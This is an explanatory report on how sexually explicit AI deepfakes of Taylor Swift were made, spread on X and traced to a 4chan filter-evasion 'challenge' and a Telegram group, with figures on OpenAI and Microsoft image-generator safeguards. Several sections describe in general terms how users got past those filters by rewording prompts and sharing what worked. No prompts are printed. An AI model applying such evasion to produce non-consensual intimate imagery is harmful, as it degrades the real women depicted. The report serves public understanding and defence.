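# The January 2024 Taylor Swift AI deepfakes: how they spread on X and where they came from

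## Image generators, their filters and the groups that tested them before 2024

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift spread across X (formerly Twitter). One post reportedly drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. Reality Defender, a company that detects AI fakes, found at least a couple of dozen different images, and some also reached Facebook, according to AP's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media*. The technology news site 404 Media traced the images to a group on the messaging service Telegram. The research firm Graphika traced them to a thread on the message board 4chan, where users were competing to get past the safeguards of commercial image generators.

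A deepfake is an image, video or recording of a real person that someone has made or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds real. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, whether they are genuine photographs or AI-made pictures. The Swift images were both deepfakes and NCII. Neither was new in 2024, but such images had become easier to make.

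### From face-swaps to typed sentences

The word "deepfake" comes from the screen name of a Reddit user who in 2017 posted pornographic videos with celebrities' faces pasted over the performers' and shared the technique in a forum. Other users soon did the same to high-school girlfriends and other private people, as VICE recounted in *The toxic online culture of AI assisted porn*. Reddit eventually closed the forum.

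Making a face-swapped fake of Swift took thousands of photographs of her face, powerful hardware and a lot of patience, according to 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet*. The resulting model worked only for her face and could only place it over another face in existing footage.

A text-to-image generator is an AI system that produces a new picture from a written description, called a prompt. Its developer does the expensive part, training it on a huge collection of captioned images, before anyone uses it. If the person in the picture is famous, the user may not need a photograph, because the model has already learned the face. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that an early version of its generator DALL-E 3 could reliably produce images of public figures on request and occasionally produced one whom nobody had named.

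*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) dates the turning point to 2022. Before then, systems that generated whole pictures from text took technical skill to run, and their output was visibly artificial. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which made roughly photorealistic images from simple prompts. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, so every request had to pass through the company's checks. In August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its files and run it themselves. It came with a filter for explicit images, but people who downloaded the model could switch the filter off. DreamBooth, a technique for teaching such a model a particular face from three to five photographs, appeared a month later and made it possible to generate images of private people too.

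Derivatives of Stable Diffusion became effective tools for making NCII. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make NCII of particular people at scale, although researchers did get some explicit material out of it. So going into 2023, there was some reason to think that a company could keep this kind of abuse rare by keeping its model behind its own filters.

### How a company guards a generator

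A filter blocks a forbidden prompt before the generator makes an image, or a forbidden image before the user sees it. Companies combine several filters with two other measures, controls on the training data and bans on users. OpenAI described its safeguards in the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, published in October 2023.

The first measure is to remove explicit images from the training data, since a model trained on little pornography should be bad at producing it. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3, but less broadly than for DALL-E 2. The DALL-E 2 filter had removed a disproportionate number of images of women and left the model biased against generating them, so OpenAI narrowed the filter to categories such as graphic sexual images. The early version of DALL-E 3 could still produce what OpenAI calls "racy" content, which includes nudity, so blocking it depended largely on the later checks.

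OpenAI also checked prompts with a classifier, a small AI model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, and with blocklists of terms and names. Inside ChatGPT, the chatbot could refuse a request or rewrite it to remove the names of public figures before passing it to the image model.

Checking the words of a prompt can't catch every request for a picture the company wants to stop, because people can describe the same picture in more ways than anyone can list. OpenAI's testers found that early versions of the system were vulnerable to harmless words used in place of forbidden ones, and OpenAI concluded that it needed several layers of defence. Users who keep trying also get a hint from each refusal about what the filter blocks, and anyone who finds a wording that works can share it with the rest of the group.

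OpenAI took 500 prompts from its early trial that it already considered likely to yield a public figure and ran them through the finished system. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, the image component (its output filter, for example) refused 29.0%, and about 0.7% produced a public figure. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance, a hundred attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success. This estimate is crude because NCII must also get past the filter for sexual content, which lowers the odds, while people who learn from their failures will succeed more often.

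The check on the finished image does not depend on wording at all, which is its great advantage. OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise racy pictures and improved it in stages:

| Test | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Racy images caught, set labelled "alpha" | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Racy images caught, 64 hard cases | 1.6% | 78.1% |
| Harmless images wrongly flagged, separate set | 22.3% | 10.4% |

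Many of the hard cases had only a small offensive area in an otherwise innocent picture, and even the final version missed 14 of the 64. A company can always make such a filter stricter, but this one was already flagging about one harmless picture in ten in that test (last row), and customers notice when harmless pictures are flagged.

In January 2024 Microsoft told AP that users who repeatedly tried to break its rules could lose access to its image tool. The company's help page *What is Image Creator?*, as it stood in May 2024, described automatic temporary suspension for repeated violations and permanent restriction after several suspensions, with a right of appeal. Such a ban presumably follows only from attempts that the system detects, so a user whose prompt and picture both pass the filters would not be counted as a violator.

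### Designer, Bing Image Creator and DALL-E

Reports on the Swift images use three product names almost interchangeably, mostly because Microsoft offered one model through two products. OpenAI built the model, DALL-E, and Microsoft gave the public access to it through Bing Image Creator and Microsoft Designer.

Microsoft added Bing Image Creator to its search engine in March 2023. The tool generated pictures from typed descriptions, using what Microsoft's *Create images with your words* (2023) called an advanced version of DALL-E. Microsoft promised OpenAI's safeguards plus additional protections of its own, including a system that blocked suspect prompts and warned the user. Microsoft's Designer also included an image generator, but was a broader tool for laying out items such as invitations and social media posts. Microsoft announced Designer in October 2022 and dropped the waiting list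 in April 2023, when it became a free public preview.

In October 2023 Microsoft put DALL-E 3 into Bing and made it free for everyone. By then people had made over a billion images with Bing Image Creator, according to Microsoft's *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*. The announcement also described a moderation system for removing harmful images, including nudity, and an invisible watermark recording when the tool had made each picture. The watermark could help identify a picture's source afterwards, but it did not stop anyone from making the picture.

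Designer got DALL-E 3 in November, as Neowin reported in *Microsoft makes another name change*. On 15 January 2024, nine days before the Swift images took off on X, Microsoft's *Bringing the full power of Copilot to more people and businesses* (2024) used a new name for Bing Image Creator, "Image Creator from Designer". From then on, "Designer" could mean either the layout tool or the renamed Bing generator. A witness who says that somebody used "Microsoft's Designer" in January 2024 has therefore identified Microsoft and DALL-E, but may not have identified which of the two tools was used.

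OpenAI's success rates cannot be applied to these products either. More than half of the refusals in the public-figure test came from ChatGPT, and OpenAI warned that its testers could get different results depending on how they accessed the model, because the protections differed. Microsoft's published rules prohibited using Image Creator for adult content and for degrading images of individuals, but they do not show how often its filters enforced those rules in late 2023.

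### The scale of AI-made NCII by the end of 2023

The best evidence on scale from that time comes from Graphika, which maps online communities for companies and governments. Its December report, *A Revealing Picture* (Lakatos, 2023), identified 34 providers in a business built on "undressing" services, which turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a fake nude. The providers' websites drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, according to the traffic analysis firm Similarweb, and 52 Telegram groups that gave access to such services had at least a million users.

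Lakatos counted 1,280 posts and comments advertising these services with referral links on Reddit and X in 2022, and more than 32,100 in 2023, a rise of 2,408%. The 2023 count appears to stop in September, so a full-year count would have shown a steeper rise. The services looked like other online shops. They offered a few free images, then sold credits from $1.99 and packages up to $299, and took payment through ordinary card processors or in cryptocurrency. A new customer could often get a fake within minutes. The services used mainstream platforms mainly for marketing and usually made the sale on their own sites or on a messaging service such as Telegram.

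These numbers measure interest and promotion, not the number of fake images or victims. *'Nudify' apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) reported the "24 million unique visitors" as 24 million people, but if the total adds up 34 separate sites, anyone who visited three of them was counted three times. The Telegram total may have the same problem, and some of the referral links came from accounts that showed signs of automation. Still, a 25-fold rise in advertising is hard to explain without a real rise in customers, because sellers do not usually keep paying for promotion that brings in nobody.

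More important for the Swift case, Lakatos was describing a different technology. He put the growth down mainly to open-weight image models, which let providers produce realistic fakes cheaply and spared their customers the trouble of running a model themselves. Filters at OpenAI or Microsoft had no bearing on that trade. His report is strong evidence that AI-made NCII had become an industry by late 2023 and says very little about how much of it came out of guarded commercial generators. (The industry has outlived the attention: Patane (2026), in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, Graphika's follow-up, found such services still multiplying.)

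The targets were overwhelmingly women. AP cited a 2019 report by the AI firm DeepTrace Labs, which found that most victims were Hollywood actors and South Korean pop singers. By 2023 the balance was probably shifting towards private individuals. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company ActiveFence that online threads about making NCII of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. The estimate is weak evidence without a starting number, but a rise is plausible because an undressing service works on anybody with a photograph online. Celebrities remained the natural target for text-to-image generators, which had already been trained on images of them.

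### 4chan and Telegram

Open-weight models were free to download, but people still tried to get around the filters on Microsoft's tools, partly because those tools were convenient. They cost nothing, ran on the company's computers and made good pictures from a sentence. The other reason has to do with the places where people gathered to do this.

4chan is an anonymous message board with a long record as a hub for offensive and extremist material. Its site-wide rules do not specifically prohibit sexually explicit AI images of real adults, as The New York Times noted in *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024). A user could therefore post a failed attempt, ask for advice and post the improved result with little risk of being identified or banned. Experts told the newspaper that people who share such content as a game do it for the sense of community and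 the cachet. On that view, trying to beat the filter is part of the attraction.

Telegram moderates lightly and allows groups of up to 200,000 people, as well as channels with unlimited audiences. Members can share images as easily as text. Its FAQ once stated that group chats were private among their participants and that the company did not process requests about them. A forum thread titled *Telegram quietly updates FAQ* recorded the later removal of that statement. In a privacy review, the Mozilla Foundation called the app a favourite of people sharing hate speech, stolen personal data and sexual images of children. Members of the group behind the Swift images joked that the publicity might get them shut down, but the newsletter Platformer described this as unlikely in *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*.

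Microsoft made DALL-E 3 free to all Bing users on 3 October 2023. Within two days, 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* reported a coordinated campaign on 4chan, with a visual guide for newcomers and instructions to spread the results on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. According to the Sun Journal, members were teaching one another to get round the safeguards, and one of their methods relied on Microsoft's Image Creator. The watchdog group Media Matters found hundreds of cases of users sharing a link to Bing's generator, according to the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports on harm from AI systems. Those posts drew more than 100,000 replies in total, many with what looked like an AI image attached. The campaign's pictures were racist and antisemitic, not sexual, but the people making them were publicly practising filter evasion on the same free tool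 more than three months before the Swift images reached X. A Microsoft spokesperson said at the time that the company was investigating and would take action as needed.

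## How the images spread on X, 24 to 29 January 2024

At least one of the Swift images had appeared online by 6 January, according to Ben Decker of the threat intelligence firm Memetica, whom AP quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches*. The images reached a mass audience on Wednesday 24 January, when a verified account on X posted some of them. (By then a verified badge was something X offered to its paying subscribers.)

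### From one post to many

The post stayed up for about 17 hours. In that time it received over 45 million views, 24,000 reposts, and hundreds of thousands of likes and bookmarks, according to a report in The Verge quoted by Platformer. The New York Times reported in *AI generated lascivious fake images of Taylor Swift storm over social media* (2024) that X suspended the account on Thursday 25 January. Outlets disagree about which day the post went viral because it was up overnight. NBC News' *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gives Wednesday, while the Daily Dot's Thalen, in *Explicit AI images of Taylor Swift got 22 million views*, gives Thursday.

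The images kept spreading after the post was removed. Other accounts had already copied them, and people were adding new fakes. Thalen found copies that had been up for six hours or more and were still getting tens of thousands of views. "Taylor Swift AI" trended on X, in some regions according to The Verge and worldwide according to Gizmodo. Reality Defender counted at least a couple of dozen distinct images, each of which could exist in any number of copies. AP reported that the most widely shared ones had a football theme.

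Early on Friday X announced that its teams were removing all the images they had identified and acting against the accounts responsible. The images were still available on other platforms that day, according to an AFP report in The Star, *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift*. Senator John Hickenlooper (2024) wrote in a letter to the heads of Meta and X that some had reached Facebook and Instagram, and SFist's *X and Other Platforms Restrict Searches for Taylor Swift* (2024) also mentions Reddit. Meta said it was working to remove them. The reported view counts all come from X and don't measure the audience elsewhere.

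### Four view counts

| Outlet | Views | Other counts | Time online |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Verge | over 45 million | 24,000 reposts | about 17 hours |
| The New York Times and AFP | 47 million | none | removed Thursday |
| NBC News | over 27 million | over 260,000 likes | 19 hours |
| Daily Dot (Thalen) | over 22 million | 154,000 likes, over 71,000 bookmarks | not given |

The simplest explanation is that all four rows describe one post, and that reporters read its view count at different times. Three of the totals are minimums, which is consistent with a count that was still rising. The Verge and The New York Times would have read it shortly before the post came down, at slightly different times, which would explain the totals of 45 and 47 million.

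NBC News reported a post that stayed up two hours longer than The Verge's but had 18 million fewer views, so the two counts can't both be final totals for one post. NBC's reporters may have read the counter hours before the suspension and worked out the duration afterwards. The likes are harder to explain. The Daily Dot's figures (the 154,000 likes come from a user it quoted) give one like for every 143 views. To reach NBC's figures, the post would have needed about 106,000 likes from its next 5 million views, or one for every 47. That is about three times the earlier rate, and there is no obvious reason for such a jump, so NBC may have counted a different post, or several posts by one account. The Independent's *‘Disgusting’ explicit Taylor Swift AI images circulated on X/Twitter despite platform rules* attributed the 27 million views to "some posts", though it was repeating other outlets'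 reporting.

The sources do not establish whether these view counts describe one post or several. The 45 million and 47 million figures very likely belong to the same post. The 22 million and 27 million figures may well be earlier counts for that post, but this is much less certain. Adding the figures together could count the same views twice. The total for all the images on X must be higher than the figure for the largest post, but nobody outside X knows by how much.

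The figures also have less independent confirmation than the number of articles suggests. Hickenlooper and SFist both took the 45 million from The Verge (SFist also moved the 17 hours to the weekend), and AFP credited its 17 hours to unnamed US media. The 45 million, the best-known figure, comes from one newsroom's reading of X's counter, and the only close check on it is the 47 million figure.

X counts a view each time it displays a post, so someone who scrolls past the same post three times adds three views. Even if each of the 45 million views had come from a different person, those viewers would equal about 18% of the 245 million people who used X on an average day in 2023. X gave that daily user figure in its answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Written Questions for Linda Yaccarino* (2024), addressed to X's chief executive at the time.

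### What carried the post

By The Verge's figures, the post averaged about 2.6 million views an hour and got roughly one repost for every 1,900 views. If all the views had come from reposts, each repost would have had to bring in 1,900 views on average. Most people's posts don't reach that many followers, though a few reposts from very large accounts could have raised the average.

Users also seem to have bookmarked the post more often than they reposted it. Thalen reported 71,000 bookmarks at 22 million views, about three times the reposts that The Verge reported at 45 million (assuming this was the same post). Bookmarks are private, so much of the audience probably found the post by means other than bookmarks or reposts, such as following the account, quote posts, links from elsewhere, and X's recommended feed, trending list and search.

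X's features probably contributed a good deal to the spread. According to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*, a search for the trending phrase brought up the images, so anyone who clicked on the trend out of curiosity was likely to see them. But a phrase trends only once many people are already using it, so the trend can't explain how the post spread in its first hours. The trend must also have led some people to copies after X had removed the original.

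The evidence on the recommended feed is weaker. A 21-year-old fan in London told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the Press Herald, that the deepfakes "consumed" her feed on Thursday morning. A recommendation system might well fill a lifelong Swift fan's feed with them, but her feed would have looked much the same if everyone she followed was talking about the images.

None of this shows how the 45 million views were divided among the routes. X could probably have worked it out, because it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it measures views, including views of posts it later removes. It also said that it does not disclose whether or to what extent it had recommended posts it later removed. When Senator Alex Padilla asked X to commit to reporting how common AI-made NCII was, the company promised to work with "all stakeholders" and offered no figures.

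### X's rules and its moderators

X's rules prohibited the images. The company allowed pornography if users marked it as sensitive, but it banned non-consensual nudity and said it had zero tolerance for it. X cited this rule on Friday. Several outlets, including CNN in *Searches for Taylor Swift on X come up empty*, instead cited X's rule on synthetic and manipulated media.

The synthetic-media rule fits the case poorly. In the version X gave the senators, a post broke the rule if its media were deceptively fabricated or deceptively shared, and were also likely to confuse the public, endanger public safety or cause serious harm, which could include targeted harassment. But X also said it would not act on media shared with commentary that made no misleading claim, and the Swift images could humiliate her without anyone mistaking them for photographs. A moderator who applied only this rule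 could have left up a picture that its poster had labelled as AI. X also has a private-media rule, under which it removes pictures when the person shown objects, but that rule does not apply to public figures.

X allowed pornography, which made enforcement harder. Software that detects nudity could flag a picture, but someone still had to decide whether the woman in it had consented. Platformer argued that this takes strong policies, dedicated teams and rapid enforcement, and that X had none of them.

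X had a faster method for known sexual images of children. It compared uploads with hashes, or digital fingerprints, of those images and could automatically suspend an account within minutes. Hash matching could not have stopped the first Swift post, because a newly generated picture has no hash on file, but it could have caught straightforward copies once X had removed the original. X told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it was still evaluating whether to join StopNCII.org, through which platforms share hashes of non-consensual intimate images of adults. The copies that stayed up for six hours are arguably better evidence of weak enforcement than the original post, which stayed up for 17, because by then X knew which images to look for.

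Many commentators blamed Elon Musk's staff cuts. X's own figures, which Australia's online safety regulator published in eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, show that trust and safety staff fell by 30% between Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022 and May 2023. The cuts were very uneven. Padilla's questions to X list the numbers behind them:

| Staff | October 2022 | May 2023 | Change |
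|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

Columbia Journalism Review's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024) said that Musk had fired most of the trust and safety team. According to X's figures, this was true of the engineers, but the number of people reviewing posts had fallen by only about 13%. Total safety staff then fell again, from 2,849 in May 2023 to about 2,300 in early 2024. Days before its chief executive was due to testify in the Senate, X announced plans to hire 100 moderators in Texas, which would replace less than a fifth of the safety staff lost since May 2023.

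The staff cuts probably slowed X's response, but it is hard to say by how much. eSafety reported that the median time to respond to users' reports about hateful posts had risen by 20%. If the removal of the Swift post slowed by the same proportion, the old team would have taken about 14 hours instead of 17. This is a crude estimate, because the median for hateful posts may not apply to such a widely discussed post. The loss of engineers may have mattered more than the loss of moderators, since engineers build the tools that find copies. X told eSafety that, as of May 2023, it had no tool designed to detect mass attacks on one person.

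### What the fans did

Swift's fans organised in group chats and under hashtags to report the images. Some of them told NBC News that mass reporting had got the images removed, and Thalen also credited the campaign with getting the account suspended.

The timing fits, and the claim is plausible for a platform that relied heavily on users' reports, but X did not say what prompted it to act. By Thursday the post was also attracting journalists, and X might well have removed it out of embarrassment, however many reports it had received. The London fan, who had joined an 80-person reporting group, said that X took down some of the most-shared posts but told her that others broke no rules. She called the process "hit and miss" in the Press Herald. Her account doesn't show whether reports or press attention prompted the removals, because the most-viewed posts would have drawn the most of both.

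Reporting an image to X did not guarantee its removal. Hickenlooper described a 17-year-old actress who had reported fake pornographic images of herself to X and could still find them there more than a month later. He thought the platforms had moved relatively quickly for Swift because she was famous. Mass reporting by fans may have been one of the ways her fame helped, so his view is compatible with the fans'. Ben Colman, Reality Defender's chief executive, objected to relying on reports because, he said, millions of people have already seen an image by the time anyone flags it.

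Fans also tried to bury the images in search results by posting ordinary pictures of Swift with the hashtag #ProtectTaylorSwift and keywords related to the fakes. This probably made the fakes harder to find, but it may also have led more people to make those searches, because each protest post that used "Taylor Swift AI" helped keep the phrase trending.

Some fans saw that drawing attention to the posts could spread them further, and one whom Thalen quoted asked others to report the posts without giving them more attention. The Verge also reported that the images spread to other accounts as users began to discuss the viral post. Discussion probably widened the audience, although nobody has measured how much of that came from protest and how much from curiosity. The 45 million views therefore do not measure how many people wanted to see the images.

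### The search block

On Saturday 27 January, searches for "Taylor Swift" on X began to return an error. CNN saw the block and received a statement from X that day, though Popular Science dates the block to Sunday. Joe Benarroch, X's head of business operations, called the block a temporary measure taken out of caution "as we prioritize safety on this issue".

Users saw no such explanation. On Sunday the message read "Something went wrong. Try reloading", according to Reuters' *Taylor Swift searches blocked on X after fake explicit images spread*, and on Monday X told them the problem was not their fault. The wording made a deliberate block look like a technical fault, which probably made it easier to believe a rumour that Musk was hiding evidence of Swift's support for Joe Biden. Snopes and PolitiFact both found the rumour false.

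Users could easily get round the block by putting quotation marks around Swift's name, which brought back normal results. CNN found that even without the quotation marks, X still showed results under the "Media" tab, where people would naturally look for pictures. The block also hid many harmless posts about Swift, presumably including some that fans had posted to drown out the fakes.

Popular Science reported that the spread of the images slowed only after X blocked the searches. The block may have helped by stopping casual searchers, but X had also been removing images for days, and interest in a viral story usually fades anyway. Decker, who saw the block as a stopgap, told AP in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that limiting search is the simplest option for a company that can't be sure it has found everything. If he was right, X still did not know where all the copies were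 when it imposed the block, two days after suspending the original account.

X lifted the block on searches for Swift's name on Monday 29 January. By Tuesday those searches worked normally, according to AP's *X restores Taylor Swift searches after deepfake explicit images triggered temporary block* (2024), but a search for "Taylor Swift AI" apparently still returned nothing.

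## How the images were traced to 4chan, Telegram and Microsoft Designer

Journalists started looking for the source of the images while X was still removing them. NBC News found that the pictures carried a watermark from a years-old website known for publishing fake nudes of celebrities. The site had a section for AI deepfakes, but NBC News still described the origin of the images as unclear. It was right to do so, because a site can put its watermark on pictures it republishes. Unless it was forged, the watermark shows that a copy passed through the site, but not who made the picture. In the Daily Mail, Hind's *Taylor Swift considering legal action over explicit deepfake images* went further, describing dozens of the images as "originally uploaded" to the site, but offered no evidence that anyone there had made them.

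### The Telegram group

On Thursday 25 January, 404 Media reported that it had found a Telegram group dedicated to abusive images of women and had seen "the exact same images" there a day before they flooded X, according to the passage Platformer quoted. The group's tools included a free Microsoft image generator. Members recommended Designer to one another, and before the images went viral, one suggested wording for getting pictures of Swift, according to Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole*.

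This is good evidence that the group had the images before they reached a mass audience. They were probably the same images, since two people who type the same prompt into a generator normally get different pictures. It is weaker evidence that the group was the source of the images on X, because whoever posted them there could have taken them from the group, the celebrity site or somewhere no reporter looked. It is even weaker evidence that members of the group made them.

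Other outlets soon blurred these distinctions. 404 Media had written that the images went viral after "jumping from" the group. The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024) presented this as a finding that the images "may have originated" there, and Gizmodo's *Taylor Swift AI Porn Is Driving Fans Ballistic* left out the "may".

SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024) objected on 29 January that the Telegram claim came only from 404 Media and that others had repeated it without confirming it. The complaint was fair, since The Verge, Gizmodo and Platformer all credited 404 Media and none reported looking at the group.

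SiliconANGLE was also sceptical about 4chan, which 404 Media had by then added to its account, tracing the viral images to both 4chan and a Telegram channel in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*. SiliconANGLE found the images widely posted on 4chan but nobody there claiming responsibility, and reasoned that a 4chan trolling campaign would have been visible across the site. This argument is not very strong, because 4chan's users are anonymous, and people who made the images to impress one another may never have planned to put them on X, so they would have had no campaign to boast about.

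SiliconANGLE also found the timing suspicious because the images so quickly led to demands for AI regulation. A more ordinary explanation is that Swift was attending National Football League playoff games that month (AP's story includes a photograph of her arriving at one on 13 January), and the most widely shared images had a football theme.

### A diffusion model and an earlier date

Reality Defender's scans gave over 90% confidence that the images came from a diffusion model, according to its *Will Taylor Swift Force People to Care About Deepfakes?* (2024). A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture that fits the prompt is left. DALL-E, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney are the best-known examples, and Reality Defender pointed out that the technology was available through thousands of apps and public models. The result makes ordinary photo editing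 unlikely but barely narrows down which tool was used. AP reported that the company did not try to determine where the images had come from.

On 26 January, AP reported that Reality Defender had found at least a couple of dozen distinct images, and three days later the company wrote of hundreds. The larger figure may include copies, or new fakes that people made after the first ones went viral. But even a couple of dozen images could have come from more than one person, so tracing one of them does not establish where the others came from.

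Ben Decker of Memetica, who dated one of the viral images to 6 January or earlier, told AP in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that the images came from a campaign to produce explicit AI images of famous women, which began on fringe platforms in 2023. He also described commenters on anonymous message boards discussing how to get around safeguards, especially those on Designer's image generator. AP did not report where he found the early copy of the image or how he matched it to the viral one.

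According to Gizmodo, Alex Kaplan, a researcher at Media Matters, had posted that AI-generated pornography of Swift had been circulating on 4chan for months. If so, people on 4chan began making such pictures of her before 6 January. That date could still be when one particular picture first appeared, or when the first such picture appeared in a particular thread.

### The 4chan challenge

Graphika's analysis, published on 5 February, added detail to much of what Decker had described. The firm traced the images to a 4chan community whose members treated making them as a game. For weeks, users had held daily competitions to find words and phrases that would get past the filters of popular image generators, according to Bloomberg News' *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. They wanted to produce sexual, and sometimes violent, images of well-known women.

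The New York Times described the thread in the most detail. Posts encouraged users to evade the safeguards on DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator, and told them to share "tips and tricks to find new ways to bypass filters". Several users received compliments on their pictures and requests for the prompts. One complained that a prompt had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit instead of nude. The complaint suggests that the filters still worked some of the time and that members counted a partial success as a failure.

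The thread's stated aim was to get around the safeguards of mainstream tools. Anyone with a suitable computer who wanted only the pictures could have run an open-weight model without a filter. Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, said that the "challenge" motivated the community and that its members saw each new restriction as another obstacle to defeat. If she is right, a stricter filter might block a particular prompt and also give the community a new challenge. López G. wanted AI companies to monitor such communities and learn how they got around safeguards, according to The Western Journal's *Creators of Explicit Taylor Swift AI Images Used Pictures*.

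Many actresses, singers and politicians featured in the community more often than Swift did, The New York Times reported. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* quoted López G. as saying that anyone could become a target, "from global celebrities to school children". Bloomberg News reported that users were still requesting pictures of Swift on 30 January, despite the attention, and that at least one asked for violent imagery.

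Swift was a minor target, which slightly supports Graphika's account, because a community set on humiliating her in particular would presumably have made more pictures of her than of anyone else. The images also seem to have become famous because of what happened to them on X, since the same people were making similar pictures of other women that never drew such an audience.

There is less public evidence for this account than the amount of coverage suggests. The three news reports all describe Graphika's analysis. They quote or paraphrase posts from the thread but do not explain how Graphika matched the viral images to it. *Abusing Athletes* (López G., 2026), a Graphika report, repeats the finding about daily challenges and links to The New York Times' article for it. Other investigators also looked at 4chan. Neowin's summary of 404 Media's work describes a 4chan thread that contained both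 the Swift images and instructions for using Designer, and Decker's account is very similar.

### Putting the dates together

| Date in January 2024 | Place | What appeared | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4chan | First explicit AI image of Swift in the thread | Graphika, in The New York Times |
| 6 or earlier | Not given | One of the images that later went viral | Decker, in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
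| 15 | Celebrity site | The Swift images | Daily Mail, cited by The New York Times |
| 17 | Telegram | Swift images | The New York Times |
| 18 | X | Swift images | The New York Times |
| 23 | Telegram | The same images that flooded X | 404 Media, quoted by Platformer |
| 24 | X | The post that went viral | Several outlets |

The 17 and 18 January dates come from a sentence in The New York Times that counted 11 and 12 days from 6 January. The newspaper wrote that the images "were said to have appeared" on Telegram but did not name who said so, so the Telegram date may be second-hand. The sentence also refers first to the first image in the thread and then to the images in general, so it does not establish that the same picture appeared at every stage.

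404 Media dates the images on Telegram to about six days later, because it saw them there a day before they spread widely on X. The two dates don't conflict, since people repost pictures in such groups and 404 Media did not claim to have found the first copy.

The accounts that trace the images to Telegram and to 4chan are compatible too. 404 Media looked for where the images had been just before they went viral, while Graphika looked for the earliest copies. A picture could have appeared on 4chan on 6 January, reached the Telegram group by 17 January and spread from there to X. Bloomberg News described this route and attributed it to Graphika. The same people may also have used both platforms.

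The celebrity site fits between them. If the images on X carried its watermark, those copies had probably passed through the site, and 15 January is early enough for that. 404 Media described the Telegram group's images as exactly the same as those on X. If that included the watermark, the group was circulating copies from the site. That would make it less likely, though still possible, that the group's members made the originals.

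The images seem to have been on X for six days before they went viral, so being posted there doesn't by itself explain their mass audience. An account with a large following may have made the difference. Gizmodo wrote that X banned an account with over 480,000 followers after fans reported it. This was plausibly the account behind the post with 45 million views, but Gizmodo did not say so.

### From the earliest copy to the maker

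The earliest known appearance of an image is only the earliest copy that investigators could find, and the search was probably uneven. 4chan is public and outsiders archive its posts, whereas a researcher has to find a Telegram group and get into it, and its members can delete what they posted. If somebody had made an image in a private group on 5 January and put it on 4chan the next day, investigators might well have found only the 4chan copy. A fuller record could therefore place the origin somewhere other than 4chan, and could make the first known appearance earlier but not later.

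Users in the thread also asked one another for prompts, which makes sense only if they believed that the people posting pictures had generated them. This makes 4chan a much more likely place for the images to have been made than the celebrity site, where a picture's appearance shows only that somebody uploaded it. But the news reports do not connect the compliments or the requests for prompts to a Swift image that went viral. A member could also have posted a picture made elsewhere and accepted the praise.

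The first explicit picture of Swift that Graphika found in the 4chan thread may not have been among those that reached X, and The New York Times did not report that it was. Decker traced an image that did go viral to the same date, so he and Graphika may well have been looking at the same post. If so, at least one viral image was in the 4chan thread on 6 January, more than a week before any reported copy on the celebrity site or Telegram. That is the most natural reading of the two reports, but AP did not report that Decker's copy was on 4chan.

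At least some of the viral images probably came from the 4chan community. It is much less certain that all of them did, because the dated evidence covers one or two pictures out of at least a couple of dozen. None of the findings identifies anyone who made the images.

### Which tool made the images

Most of the evidence for Designer concerns what people in these groups used. 404 Media found members of the Telegram group recommending it, Decker found message-board users discussing how to get around its safeguards, and Graphika found it among the targets of the 4chan challenge. In 404 Media's own test, Designer blocked a direct request for a picture of another well-known actress, but the reporters still got suggestive images of her, according to Neowin.

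This is strong evidence that people on 4chan and Telegram were using Designer to make sexual images of celebrities, but it does not show that Designer made the viral pictures of Swift. 404 Media called Designer "at least one tool" that the Telegram group used, so there may have been others. The images from 404 Media's own test were suggestive, while those on X were explicit. Some members had far more practice than the reporters and may have got Designer to produce explicit images, but some of the viral images may instead have come from an open-weight model. Nobody has published a viral image together with the prompt and the tool that produced it.

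Many reports were more definite. Platformer stated as fact that Designer had created the images. Columbia Journalism Review attributed the same claim to 404 Media, whose headline referred to the loophole "That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift". The article itself said only that the images came from places where people were using Designer to make images of celebrities.

Microsoft did not confirm the connection in the weeks after the images spread. It told reporters that it could not reproduce the images, that its explicit-content filters had been running and that it had found no evidence "that they were bypassed so far", according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*. DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* reported that the company's investigation could not confirm whether Designer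 had made the images on X. On 5 February Microsoft was still investigating but had already strengthened its safeguards.

This is only weak evidence against Designer being the source. Microsoft's staff may not have known the right prompts or made enough attempts. The lack of a recorded bypass is also weak evidence, because filters don't normally record the pictures they miss. Microsoft's statement doesn't contradict 404 Media's test, because the company was referring to its filters for explicit content, while the reporters got past a block on a name and received only suggestive pictures.

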